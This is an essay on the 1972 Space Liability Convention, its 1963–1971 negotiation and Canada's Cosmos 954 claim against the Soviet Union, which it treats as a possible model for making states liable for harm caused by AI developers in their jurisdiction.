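# The 1972 Space Liability Convention and the Cosmos 954 claim as a model for AI harm

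## What the Convention says and how it departs from ordinary international law

The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Convention) makes states pay for damage done by rockets, satellites and their debris. The launching state must pay, meaning any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If the object falls on another country and causes damage, the launching state owes compensation even if nobody was careless, and even if a private company built and flew the object. Only one formal claim has been made (Pedrazzi 2008, *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*). Canada brought it in 1979, a year after the Soviet nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 fell on its territory, and the Soviet Union paid about half of what Canada claimed.

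Rules of this kind are rare. International law does not normally hold a government liable for harm its companies cause to people abroad, provided the government itself took reasonable care. The Convention is therefore a possible model for harm from artificial intelligence, where companies in a few countries build systems that people everywhere can use and misuse.

### Private companies under the ordinary rule

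State responsibility is the general law on what a state owes when it breaks an international obligation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the rules in a series of articles in 2001, and courts and governments now commonly start from them. A state is responsible only if the conduct in question breaches an obligation that binds the state and counts as the state's own. Lawyers call treating a person's conduct as the state's "attribution".

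Ordinary international law attributes to a state what its organs, such as ministries, army units and courts, do in their official capacity, even when an official exceeds orders. It attributes a private person's conduct to the state only in special cases, chiefly where the state instructs that person or directs or controls what the person does. The threshold is high. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' violations of the laws of war to the United States because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. A company falls far short of this threshold if its only ties to a state are that it has its seat there, pays tax there and holds a licence from a regulator.

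A government can still breach international law by failing to act. It has a duty, called due diligence, to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied a version of this duty in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them.

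A state meets the duty if it had adequate laws, enforced them and reacted to warnings, regardless of what harm followed. How much care is reasonable depends on how serious and foreseeable the danger was and on what the state could do. The injured state therefore has to prove that the other state failed to take reasonable care, often with evidence held by the other government. If the regulator did its job and a company caused harm anyway, the injured state has no claim against the government. The victims' only recourse is usually to sue the company, quite possibly in a foreign court.

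### The 1967 Outer Space Treaty

States agreed to different rules in the Outer Space Treaty, which sets out the basic principles for what they and their companies do in space, including in orbit and on the Moon. Two of its articles are relevant here.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them on. Non-governmental activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". On what Pedrazzi describes as the prevailing interpretation, Article VI automatically attributes all private space activities to the national state, which is a large exception to the rules that the International Law Commission codified. Nobody has to show that the government directed the company or that the regulator was negligent. For instance, the treaty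 obliges states to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon, so a company that contaminates it puts its state in breach.

Pedrazzi defended a narrower reading in a 1996 book. On this view, the state's responsibility consists of its duties to authorise and supervise, and a state that can show it fulfilled them is not responsible for the harm. That would bring Article VI back quite close to due diligence, although the state would bear the burden of proof instead of the victim.

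Article VI also leaves open which state is the "appropriate" one. Pedrazzi thinks that the state from whose territory a company operates and the state of the company's nationality would both generally qualify, so one private venture may have several responsible states. Governments are still arguing about this. In April 2026, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, Canada's delegate pointed out that companies now incorporate and do business in several countries at once, and that the appropriate state is sometimes not obvious. Canada suggested that a state that chooses to authorise a foreign company thereby takes on the duty to supervise it.

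Article VII is about compensation. A state that launches an object into space, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch is "internationally liable" for damage that the object does to another state party or to its people, on Earth, in the air or in space. The text does not require fault, or even a wrongful act. It also does not link this liability to Article VI, and Pedrazzi finds the relationship between the two provisions unclear.

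I would be wrong to treat them as one rule in two parts, because they reach private companies by separate routes.

Under Article VI, a state is responsible for a company's activity because that activity counts as national. Under Article VII, a state is liable if the rocket was launched from its territory, regardless of who owned the rocket or what part the government played in the flight.

Article VII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty left open whether a liable state had any defence, how to measure the loss and how to bring a claim. The Convention was meant to fill these gaps.

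### The Convention's main articles

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on 29 November 1971, and it came into force on 1 September 1972. Its Articles VI and VII, on defences and excluded victims, are unrelated to Articles VI and VII of the Outer Space Treaty.

Article I of the Convention defines "damage" as loss of life, personal injury "or other impairment of health", and loss of or damage to public or private property. "Launching" includes attempted launching, so a rocket that explodes on the way up is covered. A "space object" includes its component parts, the launch vehicle and the parts of that vehicle, so the term covers a spent rocket stage or a loose fuel tank. Pedrazzi reads the definitions as aimed chiefly at physical damage from an impact, or possibly from contamination after one. It remains an open question whether other effects, such as a satellite's radio emissions,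 could also count as damage under the Convention.

Under Article II, the Convention's best-known rule, a launching state is "absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant state must show that a space object caused the damage and that the other state is a launching state of that object. It need not show fault, and the launching state is liable even if it proves that it took every precaution. Pedrazzi calls absolute liability "quite unique in international law" and connects it with the position of the victims, who have no part in the venture that injures them.

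For damage elsewhere, Article III applies a weaker rule. If one state's satellite hits another's in orbit, the launching state pays only when it, or someone it answers for, such as a company it licensed, was at fault. The Convention does not define fault, and Pedrazzi expects the rule to be hard to apply while there are no clear standards of diligence for operators in space.

Article VI allows one narrow defence to absolute liability. The launching state escapes liability only to the extent that it proves the damage resulted from gross negligence, or from an intention to cause damage, on the part of the claimant state or people it represents. Ordinary carelessness by the victim is not enough, and Article VI makes no exception for a storm or for sabotage by a third party. The launching state loses even this defence if the damage resulted from its own violation of international law.

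Article VII excludes two groups of victims from the Convention. The first is the launching state's own nationals, so a French farmer whose barn is hit by a French rocket stage has to rely on French law. The second is foreigners who are helping to operate the space object, or who are close to a planned launch or recovery area at the launching state's invitation.

Article XII requires compensation that restores the victim to "the condition which would have existed if the damage had not occurred". The Convention sets no ceiling on the amount, so a launching state cannot know in advance the most it might owe. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage also requires no proof of fault, but it makes the reactor's operator liable and lets the state where the reactor stands limit the amount.

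The Convention has no court. Claims go from government to government, and if talks fail, a Claims Commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it should be. Pedrazzi considers this the main flaw of the arrangement.

The Convention had 100 parties on 1 January 2025, against 116 for the Outer Space Treaty, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). They include the main spacefaring states. A Dutch government list, Verdragenbank's *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects*, shows the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union joining in October 1973, Canada and France in 1975, and China in 1988. Other states are still joining. The Philippines signed in August 1972, and its delegate told a United Nations meeting in April 2026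 that the Convention was before the Philippine Senate.

### Responsibility and liability

Responsibility and liability are often confused, and French uses one word, *responsabilité*, for both. A state is responsible when it breaks an obligation, and it must then stop the breach and make reparation for the injury. Liability under the Convention arises from damage. Launching a satellite is lawful and remains so after an accident, so the state may launch another, but it must pay for the damage the first one caused. The only basis Pedrazzi can find for this scheme is the equitable sharing of damage from activities that are dangerous but thought to benefit humanity.

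Pedrazzi concedes that opinion is "far from being unanimous" on whether liability under the Convention is independent of a wrongful act. One could instead treat the damage itself as the wrong. The distinction hardly affects the amount of compensation, because Article XII's standard of full restoration also applies to wrongful acts. The distinction would matter more to a state that wanted the launches to stop.

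Suppose a licensed private company launches a rocket from state A, and a spent stage destroys a warehouse in state B. No one was careless or broke a rule. Under ordinary international law, A owes nothing, because no organ of A caused the damage and A did not fail in due diligence. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty treats the launch as A's own activity, but B must still identify an obligation that the launch violated. Under Article II of the Convention, A must pay for the warehouse without B having to show any violation.

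Suppose the company causes no damage on the ground but breaks a rule of the Outer Space Treaty and hides this from an attentive regulator. The Convention does not apply, because there is nothing to compensate. Under ordinary law, other states would have no complaint against A. But on the prevailing reading of Article VI, A is responsible for the breach.

Outside space, states have been reluctant to go this far. The International Law Commission took up liability for lawful but harmful activities as a separate subject, and its special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, delivered a first report in 1980. The work ended in 2006 with non-binding principles on hazardous activities, under which the operator should be the first source of compensation and the state should make sure that compensation is available.

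### AI developers and their host states

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, work in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China, but the people their models harm may live anywhere. If criminals use a model from one country to shut down hospitals in another, no treaty makes the host state, meaning the state with jurisdiction over the developer, pay for the harm. Under the ordinary rule, a private developer's conduct is not the host state's conduct. The injured state would have to prove that the host state failed to exercise due diligence, and governments have not agreed on what reasonable care over an AI developer involves. AI law has no counterpart to Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty that would attribute the developer's conduct to the host state, and none to Article II of the Convention that would make the host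 state pay without proof of fault.

The Convention already applies if AI software on board a satellite steers it into another country's spacecraft or brings it down on a town, because the satellite is a space object. The main difficulty is deciding what fault means under Article III when no person chose the manoeuvre. For a model that runs in a data centre, the Convention is only an analogy, and states would have to agree on a new rule before anyone could bring a similar claim.

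## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept liability, 1963 to 1972

In the early 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union could put anything into orbit, so a rule that made launching states pay for damage would fall on them. Nobody could have forced the rule on them, because governments negotiated the Convention in the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus. *Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (Hosenball, 1978) explains that any single member can stop a text from leaving the subcommittee. Both powers were members, and after nine years of argument both allowed the Convention to go forward.

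### The bargain over private companies

The Soviet Union wanted to ban companies from space. Its delegate told the subcommittee in one of the early sessions that a ban would "ensure that no irresponsible acts were perpetrated". Czechoslovakia took the same position, according to *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1973), an article in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law that follows the delegates' positions meeting by meeting. The United States wanted to allow companies in space. In 1962 Congress had provided for a privately owned company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, to run a commercial satellite network.

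The compromise allowed private companies to operate in space but made states responsible for their activities. Pedrazzi describes it as a middle way between the American and Soviet positions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1963 in a non-binding Declaration of Legal Principles, and in 1967 it became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Because the Soviet Union had no private space companies, the new responsibility fell mostly on the United States, which had to answer for its satellite corporation and every American company that followed.

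The 1963 Declaration also contained the sentence on liability that became Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. Herbert Reis, the chief US negotiator from 1967, recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to include it (Reis 1978, *Some Reflections on the Liability Convention for Outer Space*). Neither conceded much, because each had already proposed something similar. SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a survey of space treaties, quotes both drafts. In December 1962 the United States proposed that a launcher be "internationally liable for personal injury, loss of life, or property damage" on the ground or in the air. In April 1963 the Soviet Union proposed that a state bear "international responsibility for damage" to foreign states and their people, with no limit on where the damage happened.

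The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the principle of liability before serious work on a treaty began, and the long argument that followed was about terms. The principle was worth little without them, and Reis thought the prospect of collecting compensation under it was "at best obscure and at worst slim".

### Slow progress on a text

Belgium submitted a working paper in April 1963, and the United States and Hungary followed with full draft conventions. According to Reis, the Soviet Union preferred not to make proposals in its own name and relied on Hungary. Reis says this was true throughout the negotiations, but the list of negotiating records kept by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, includes Soviet working papers from 1968, 1969 and 1970.

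The 1965 session achieved very little. Gaither (1965), in *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*, a since declassified account for the Secretary of State, blamed Soviet unwillingness to sign anything new with the United States during the Vietnam War. When the Polish chairman tried to write down what the delegates had agreed, the Soviet delegation protested, and only three general points survived:

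- the treaty would cover damage on Earth, in the air and in space;
- a state that launched alone would be liable, including for attempted launches;
- international organisations would be liable for their own space activities.

Work on the Outer Space Treaty then interrupted the talks in 1966. By the 1968 session the subcommittee had five drafts, from the United States, Hungary, Belgium, India and Italy.

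### Absolute or fault liability

*Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft* (Hailbronner, 1970) reports general agreement that the launching state should pay for damage to people on the ground without proof of fault. Reis supported this because neither a victim nor the victim's government could realistically show that a foreign launch authority had been negligent. The French delegate thought it fair because only the launching state benefited from the flight.

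Hungary's draft would have excused a launching state from liability when a natural disaster caused the accident, but only the Soviet bloc supported this. The Bulgarian delegate made the best case for the exception, arguing that if space activity benefits all mankind, all states should share the risk. The Yearbook article sides with the majority but concedes that this point was valid. The British and Indian delegates replied that the only relevant question was whether the damage would have happened without the launch. Hungary offered to drop the exception in 1968, after many delegates had called the term "natural disaster" too vague.

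The Soviet bloc had more success with another demand, shared by India and Italy, that a state whose activity breaks international law should lose every defence against liability. Article VI of the Convention includes this rule. Reis connected the demand with the bloc's campaign against observing the Earth from space. If that is right, the demand's supporters were thinking of American spy satellites.

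The United States changed its position on collisions in orbit twice. Its first draft left them out, so that each side would bear its own loss. Its next draft applied absolute liability everywhere, and no other delegation liked it. The Mexican delegate objected that it could lead to absurd results. If a cheap satellite belonging to state A hit an expensive space laboratory belonging to state B, and each state were absolutely liable to the other, A would pay for the laboratory and get back only the price of a small satellite, even if B caused the crash. In 1968 the United States drew on Hungarian and Japanese proposals to put forward a text that required fault for such collisions, and the subcommittee accepted the distinction now in Article III.

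### The ceiling and nuclear damage

The United States was the main advocate of a limit on liability. Hailbronner finds a limit only in the American draft, but the Yearbook article finds one in Hungary's as well. Neither draft named a figure. The American delegate pointed out that other treaties on liability without fault had limits. A 1960 European convention on nuclear energy limited liability to $15 million, and the United States had agreed to a $500 million limit with several countries whose ports its nuclear-powered ship *Savannah* was to visit. The delegate said the limit could be high enough to cover all foreseeable damage and that states could revise it from time to time.

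A large majority opposed a limit on liability. The Indian delegate argued that the nuclear treaties came with safety rules and inspections, while nobody knew what precautions the launching states would take. The British delegate noted that those treaties protected private operators, whereas under the space convention a state would have to pay. Iran's representative feared that a limit would make launching states less careful. Australia, Belgium, Canada and Iran were willing to accept a very high ceiling if victims could claim the excess under general international law, and the Americans seem to have been open to this.

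The ceiling on liability was still in dispute when the 1969 session ended, and the text that the subcommittee adopted in June 1971 has none. Reis does not explain the change, but he lists the four things that the United States considered essential in the 1960s: liability without fault, a meaningful standard of compensation, no duty to go through the launching state's courts first, and an impartial commission. The list does not include a ceiling, which suggests that the United States could give it up without losing what it most wanted.

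The delegates split differently over nuclear damage. Austria and the Soviet bloc, except Czechoslovakia, wanted to leave it for a separate treaty. In June 1968, less than ten years before the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down on Canada with a nuclear reactor aboard, the Soviet and Hungarian delegates argued that the risk was minimal and that there was no hurry.

Canada and other countries argued that the Convention should cover nuclear damage. Canada's delegate said that a claimant could hardly separate radiation damage from damage caused by impact or explosion. India offered to accept the exclusion of nuclear damage if the space powers declared that they would not put nuclear material on space objects. The Soviet bloc eventually gave way, and the Convention covers nuclear damage with no special limit. If the Convention had excluded it, Canada would have had to claim for Cosmos 954 under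 the single general sentence in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty.

### Whose law, and whether an award would bind

The Soviet Union and Hungary wanted the launching state's law to determine how much it owed, but that state could then have passed a statute to reduce its debt. A larger group, including Belgium, France, Australia and Brazil, preferred the law of the place where the damage happened. That would have helped victims, who know their own law, but a claimant state could have passed a law to increase the compensation. The rule also would not have settled which law applied to a collision in orbit or damage to a ship on the high seas.

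The United States and Italy proposed international law and equity instead. The Soviet and Hungarian delegates at first called this too vague. The subcommittee agreed on international law in 1969. Hailbronner counts this as the only one of six open questions that the session resolved. The final text adds "the principles of justice and equity" and the standard of full restoration.

The dispute over awards nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. Western governments wanted a third party to settle any claim that the two governments involved could not. The Soviet Union would accept neither an arbitral commission nor the International Court of Justice. Hungary proposed a committee with equal numbers from each side. The American delegate observed that in a simple case this would mean one representative of the launching state and one of the claimant. The committee could not reach a decision if the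 two disagreed.

Under the eventual compromise, either government can insist on a commission with a neutral chair, but not on a binding award. Canada, which later brought the Cosmos 954 claim, was one of four states that found this provision and the article on compensation inadequate. It abstained, along with Iran, Japan and Sweden, when the General Assembly approved the Convention by 93 votes to none in November 1971.

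### Why the two powers consented

One common explanation is that each power accepted liability because it might be the other's victim. There is direct evidence of this for the United States. Reis writes that the fundamental purpose was to secure prompt and fair compensation for American citizens injured by falling pieces of a foreign payload or rocket. The danger was real, since the negotiating records include American letters of September 1970 about four objects from space recovered in the United States.

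There is much less evidence for this in the Soviet case. Neither Reis nor Hailbronner gives Moscow's own reasons for agreeing, and most of the Soviet bloc's proposals are what one would expect from a government that thought more about paying compensation than collecting it. They would have applied the paying state's own law, allowed a natural-disaster defence, excluded nuclear damage and made awards non-binding. The United States also bargained partly as a future debtor when it asked for a ceiling on liability, but it wanted a treaty under which it could claim and pushed for one from 1962 on.

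Both countries may have accepted liability because they expected losses to be low. Hailbronner could cite only small incidents that had done little or no damage to outsiders. He thought the bigger danger was a rocket crashing soon after launch, when as much as three quarters of its fuel might still be on board. Such a crash would often happen in the launching state and hurt its own people, whom the Convention excludes. Later figures support the optimism about debris. According to Hosenball, 6,190 tracked objects had fallen out of orbit by the spring of 1978, and fragments had been found on the ground from fewer than 100 of them.

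It is reasonable to infer that the two governments accepted the treaty because they expected to pay little, but the record of their arguments does not establish this. The Soviet delegate cited the small risk as a reason to leave out nuclear damage, and the American delegate cited predictable losses as a reason for a ceiling. Both lost those arguments, and their governments accepted the treaty anyway. The related idea that launches were few is weaker, because by the late 1960s the two countries together were making more than a hundred successful launches a year.

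There is better evidence that states controlled launches at the time than that this control led the two governments to accept liability. Hailbronner complained in 1970 that the delegates relied too much on the assumption that only states would be active in space. He expected many private launches before long and wanted companies to pay for damage first, backed by compulsory insurance and the state. The delegates did not adopt this approach, and the Convention does not mention private launches. The United States and the Soviet Union were accepting liability mainly for rockets that they ordered, paid for and could ground, whereas a state that accepted liability for AI would be responsible for harm caused by private companies from the start.

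The clearest evidence is of pressure from countries without rockets. Early in the talks, Sierra Leone's delegate said that liability mattered especially to such countries because they were potential victims. Australia, France and Japan suggested that a country should have to return a fallen space object only if the launching state paid for the damage. This would have given countries without rockets bargaining power, but states concluded the 1968 agreement on returning astronauts and space objects before they had agreed on a liability treaty. In March 1969 India brought the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium and Hungary together in New Delhi to break an impasse, and Reis doubts that there would have been a convention without this effort. That December the General Assembly expressed its "deepest dissatisfaction" with the delay.

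The pressure probably helped to defeat the liability ceiling and the nuclear exclusion, since one or both of the space powers gave way to the majority on each point, but it could not produce binding awards. Reis believed that the space powers would treat claims fairly because they needed the cooperation of other countries, which gave them a reason to pay as well as to sign. However, he wrote this in 1978 in defense of a treaty he had helped negotiate.

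General relations between the two powers may also have mattered. If the Vietnam War explains the Soviet refusals of 1965, as Gaither thought, the thaw of the early 1970s could explain the later flexibility. The Convention opened for signature in March 1972, two months before the two countries signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but there is no other evidence for it.

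The firmest evidence on the Soviet side is the condition Moscow held to throughout, that no outside body could order it to pay. With that condition met, it accepted that it could be absolutely liable, with no upper limit. The Yearbook article concludes that there would probably have been no convention without the compromise on awards.

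## Cosmos 954: the crash, the search and the settlement

The Convention had been in force for five years when the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 from Baikonur on 18 September 1977. The satellite was one of a series of military radar satellites that tracked American warships so Soviet ships and submarines could target them with missiles. The Soviet news agency TASS described it as carrying scientific equipment for exploring space.

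Cosmos 954 used a small nuclear reactor to power its radar. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) explains that the radar needed a lot of power and had to fly low, at about 250 km. At that height, air drag on large solar panels would have brought the satellite down early, and the panels would have produced no power in the Earth's shadow. The satellite carried about 45 kg of enriched uranium, according to *Operation Morning Light* (Dean and Lackenbauer, 2018), an edition of the Canadian military's report on the search.

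The designers relied on two safeguards. A rocket motor was meant to lift the reactor to a "burial" orbit 750 to 1,000 km up, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If that failed, the reactor was meant to fall and burn up in the upper atmosphere. Cosmos 954's reactor never reached the higher orbit and did not burn up completely when it fell.

Soviet operators lost control of the satellite on 28 October 1977. On 6 January 1978 it suddenly lost pressure and began to fall faster. The cause is still unknown, but Pietkiewicz thinks a software fault in the propulsion system is most likely. The Soviet academician Leonid Sedov told TASS in February 1978 that the satellite might have hit another object. The CIA memorandum *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (March 1978) treats this as a face-saving explanation.

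Under Article II of the Convention, Canada did not have to prove what went wrong inside the secret military satellite. A fault rule would have required that proof, and only the Soviet Union held the evidence. A state harmed by an AI model could face much the same problem under a fault rule, because the developer would hold the training records and the logs.

### Warnings and unanswered questions

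American trackers noticed in November 1977 that the satellite's orbit was decaying, and in December the US National Security Council set up a group to plan for a crash. Dean and Lackenbauer reprint an American chronology of what came next. On 12 January 1978 the United States asked the Soviet Union about the satellite. Two days later Moscow confirmed that the satellite carried a reactor and was out of control. On 18 January the Americans told their allies, and Pietkiewicz lists Canada among the governments informed.

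The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning. According to the CIA memorandum, it first publicly acknowledged that the satellite was in trouble on 24 January, the day the satellite fell. Canada had known of the danger for six days, but only from the United States. The Soviet Union could fairly reply that nobody knew where the satellite would land, but it did have information to share, since it had been answering American questions about the reactor for ten days.

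Cosmos 954 entered the atmosphere north of the Queen Charlotte Islands, off Canada's Pacific coast, at 11:53 GMT on 24 January 1978. It broke up within about three minutes and scattered debris along some 800 km of the Northwest Territories, from Great Slave Lake to the area north of Baker Lake. Some debris also reached Alberta and Saskatchewan. President Carter called Prime Minister Trudeau within minutes to offer help, and Trudeau accepted.

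On the day of the crash, a Canadian official told the Soviet ambassador, Alexander Yakovlev, that Canada was surprised to have had no notice, and asked for precise information about the reactor. Yakovlev replied that any surviving parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands. He expected only insignificant local pollution, because the reactor was designed to be destroyed completely on re-entry. Canada's Statement of Claim describes this exchange and is reproduced in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), available on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA.

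Yakovlev also offered to send Soviet specialists to help with the clean-up. The Canadians answered that they urgently needed information. According to *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the claim (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), Canada turned the offer down. Schwartz and Berlin suggest that Moscow may have suspected the searchers of wanting to learn how the satellite was built, but found no indication that a substantial part of the costs Canada claimed was spent on gathering intelligence.

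Canada repeated its questions on 27 January and put them in an aide-memoire on 8 February. It wanted to know, among other things, the composition of the fuel, the shielding around it and the area over which debris would have spread. It wrote again on 28 February and 13 April. The Soviet embassy sent three notes in reply:

- On 20 February it regretted that Canada was searching without Soviet specialists, and left the questions unanswered.
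- On 21 March it confirmed that the reactor ran on enriched uranium and repeated that the design provided for its destruction. It did not want the debris back.
- On 31 May it answered the technical questions. It added that Soviet specialists thought the radiation generally safe for the population, and that the Soviet Union would have called off such a search on its own soil.

By 31 May the main search had been over for more than a month, although Canada acknowledged that the last note helped it decide what to do next. Scientists were also working out some of the answers themselves. *Morning light cleanup and recovery operation* (Landingham and Casey, 2012) identifies the fuel as an alloy of uranium with about 10% molybdenum, based on simulations at an American laboratory and fuel debris examined at a Canadian one.

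In its claim, Canada argued that the Soviet Union had failed to limit the harm because it gave no warning and answered Canada's questions late. Canada did not need this argument to establish liability under Article II. The argument was probably more useful for justifying the amount claimed, since Canada had good reason to search widely when it did not know what had fallen on its territory.

### The search and what it found

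Canada's armed forces and its nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, jointly ran the search, called Operation Morning Light. The Government of Canada's *Operation Morning Light (1978)* reports that hundreds of Canadian personnel took part, along with a US Nuclear Emergency Search Team of 120. Transport aircraft flew back and forth with gamma-ray spectrometers, which detect radiation and help identify its source. Helicopters then took crews to wherever the instruments had picked up a signal. A spectrometer from the Geological Survey of Canada, which had developed the technology partly for mineral exploration, made the first find on the frozen surface of Great Slave Lake.

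The temperature fell below -40°C, and spectrometers and computers kept failing in the cold. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light* puts the search area at more than 124,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England, and the flying time at more than 4,500 hours. The spring thaw ended the first phase on 20 April 1978. Canada's accounts date the second phase from 21 April to 15 October, though searching resumed only in July, under contract from the Atomic Energy Control Board.

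The searchers recovered about 66 kg of wreckage. All of it was radioactive except one 17.7 kg piece, according to Dean and Lackenbauer. Some pieces of the reactor core lay on the ice in the middle of Great Slave Lake and were radioactive enough to kill. The most radioactive was a flake about the size of a nickel, which a crew picked up on 23 February.

Accounts differ on how much of the reactor's radioactive material the searchers recovered. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013), part of the US Department of Energy, puts it at more than 90%. Legion Magazine, a Canadian veterans' magazine, writes that searchers located less than 1% of the nuclear power source. According to Pietkiewicz, core fragments made up only 0.1% of the mass collected, which works out to about 65 grams.

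The low figures are much more plausible. According to the American agency's own fact sheet, the core disintegrated into microscopic particles that nobody could collect, which is hard to reconcile with recovering 90% of it. Schwartz and Berlin wrote in 1982 that much of the core had still not been located. Canadian and American experts judged that the remaining particles posed a minimal health hazard.

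Canada's claim lists no deaths, injuries or wrecked buildings. Canada asked only for the cost of finding, testing and removing debris, and lawyers disagree over whether the Convention covers such costs.

### The sums

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the anniversary of the crash and so just inside the Convention's one-year time limit. It gave these figures:

| | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
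| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Both phases | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

The claim was well below the total because Canada asked only for incremental costs, those it would not have had without the crash. The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that these were believed to include additional travel, overtime and equipment rental, but not regular salaries. This probably explains the difference between the phases, since soldiers and aircraft that the government was already paying for did much of the work in the first, while contractors did the second.

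*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), an article on the claim in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law, attributes the choice to a strict interpretation of Article XII of the Convention. Article XII calls for compensation that restores the victim to its position before the damage, and Canada would have paid its soldiers even if the satellite had stayed in orbit.

Canada's claim also left out what the Americans had spent. Schwartz and Berlin give an estimate of three million dollars, two million of it incremental, and note that the United States had never made repayment a condition of its help. Another reason they consider the claim modest is that Canada didn't ask for interest on its losses, though it could have.

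A few weeks later, in a message of 15 March 1979, Canada corrected its phase II costs downward, according to an editors' note in *Canada* (1979), a reprint of the claim in the journal International Legal Materials. UPI (1981) reported that the claim fell from $5.13 million to $5.12 million, apparently in US dollars.

The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about 50% of the original claim and 21% of the stated cost of the search. Canada never asked for more than 43% of that cost, so the 21% figure is a poor measure of how well it bargained.

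### The legal grounds

Canada relied on four grounds, in this order:

1. **Article II of the Convention.** The Soviet Union was the launching state and therefore absolutely liable. Radioactive debris had made part of Canada's territory unfit for use, which Canada called "damage to property".
2. **Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty.** The general rule of 1967 also made the Soviet Union liable for the consequences.
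3. **Violation of sovereignty.** The satellite had entered Canadian air space and left dangerous material on Canadian soil without permission. Canada argued that the trespass alone was a violation.
4. **Absolute liability as a general principle of law.** Canada argued that the principle applied to all fields with a high degree of risk, because so many treaties contained it.

Canada's claim quoted Article II of the Convention and put it first, and the 1989 Yearbook article describes the claim as based primarily on the Convention. Pietkiewicz is therefore mistaken in writing that Canada did not file its claim under any particular legal norm.

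Article II was also by far the easiest ground to argue. Nobody disputed where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it, and a Soviet representative, Academician Fedorov, had confirmed its origin at a UN meeting on 14 February 1978. The only questions left were whether Canada had suffered damage and how much.

Schwartz and Berlin consider how the other grounds would have fared before a tribunal, and conclude that none could have given Canada more than the Convention did. States had spent years turning the single sentence in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty into detailed rules. Schwartz and Berlin argue that it would make little sense if a party to those rules could go back to the vaguer sentence whenever it wanted a better result. Canada had an especially weak case for doing so, since it was using the Convention's procedure and benefiting from not having to prove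 fault.

They call the argument from trespass alone "extremely weak". In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a tribunal held Canada liable in 1938 and 1941 for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia, but those fumes had damaged crops in Washington State. In the *Lake Lanoux* case of 1957, the tribunal accepted that France could change the flow of a river into Spain so long as this did no serious injury. Canada had once won $25,000 from the United States for an affront that caused it no financial loss, after an American revenue ship sank the Canadian smuggling vessel *I'm Alone*. But that sinking was deliberate, and nobody thought the Soviet Union had intended its reactor to fall on Canada.

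In a note of 2 May 1979, the Soviet Union also pointed to the treaty articles that require states to return astronauts and space objects that land on their territory by accident. Schwartz and Berlin accept these articles as evidence that states tolerate unintended landings, but they do not think this tolerance excuses a launching state from paying for actual damage.

The sovereignty argument was stronger when based on the contamination. Schwartz and Berlin think Canada could have recovered its clean-up costs under general international law even without the Convention. They also see a strong case that general international law makes states strictly liable for damage caused by satellites.

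I doubt this last claim, and so did Soviet jurists. A 1976 Soviet textbook held that customs from activities on Earth could not govern space, and that states should make space law by treaty. The treaties Canada cited can also support the opposite conclusion. If absolute liability for dangerous activities were already general law, states would have had less reason to negotiate it separately for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The International Law Commission's later work on hazardous activities ended in non-binding principles, which also suggests that no such general law existed.

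Canada's fourth ground, the argument from general principles, was weak, but Canada did not need it because it could rely on Article II of the Liability Convention. A state injured by a foreign AI model has no such treaty, so it might have to win on general principles.

### The protocol of 2 April 1981

Canada and the Soviet Union began talks in February 1980, more than a year after Canada presented its claim. They met again in June and in November, when they reached a tentative agreement. Canada's ambassador, Geoffrey Pearson, and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, N. S. Ryzhov, signed the final protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981.

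The protocol is short, with three articles in the official text from the Government of Canada (1981). Under Article 1, the Soviet Union "shall pay" three million Canadian dollars in final settlement of "all matters connected with the disintegration" of Cosmos 954. Under Article 2, Canada "shall accept" the money in settlement of the same matters, "including the claim advanced by Canada in this respect". Article 3 brings the protocol into force on signature.

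The settlement text does not mention the Convention or any other source of law, and does not use the words "liability", "damage" or "compensation". The Soviet Union accepted that the satellite was Soviet and that it had disintegrated, but did not accept that it already owed Canada anything when it signed. The text also does not break down the three million dollars, so it is unclear which of Canada's costs, if any in particular, the Soviet Union agreed to cover.

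However, the protocol does not deny liability. It contains no phrase such as "ex gratia", the standard term governments use for a voluntary payment made without accepting liability. The United States used that term in 1955 when it paid Japan $2 million after US nuclear tests injured Japanese fishermen.

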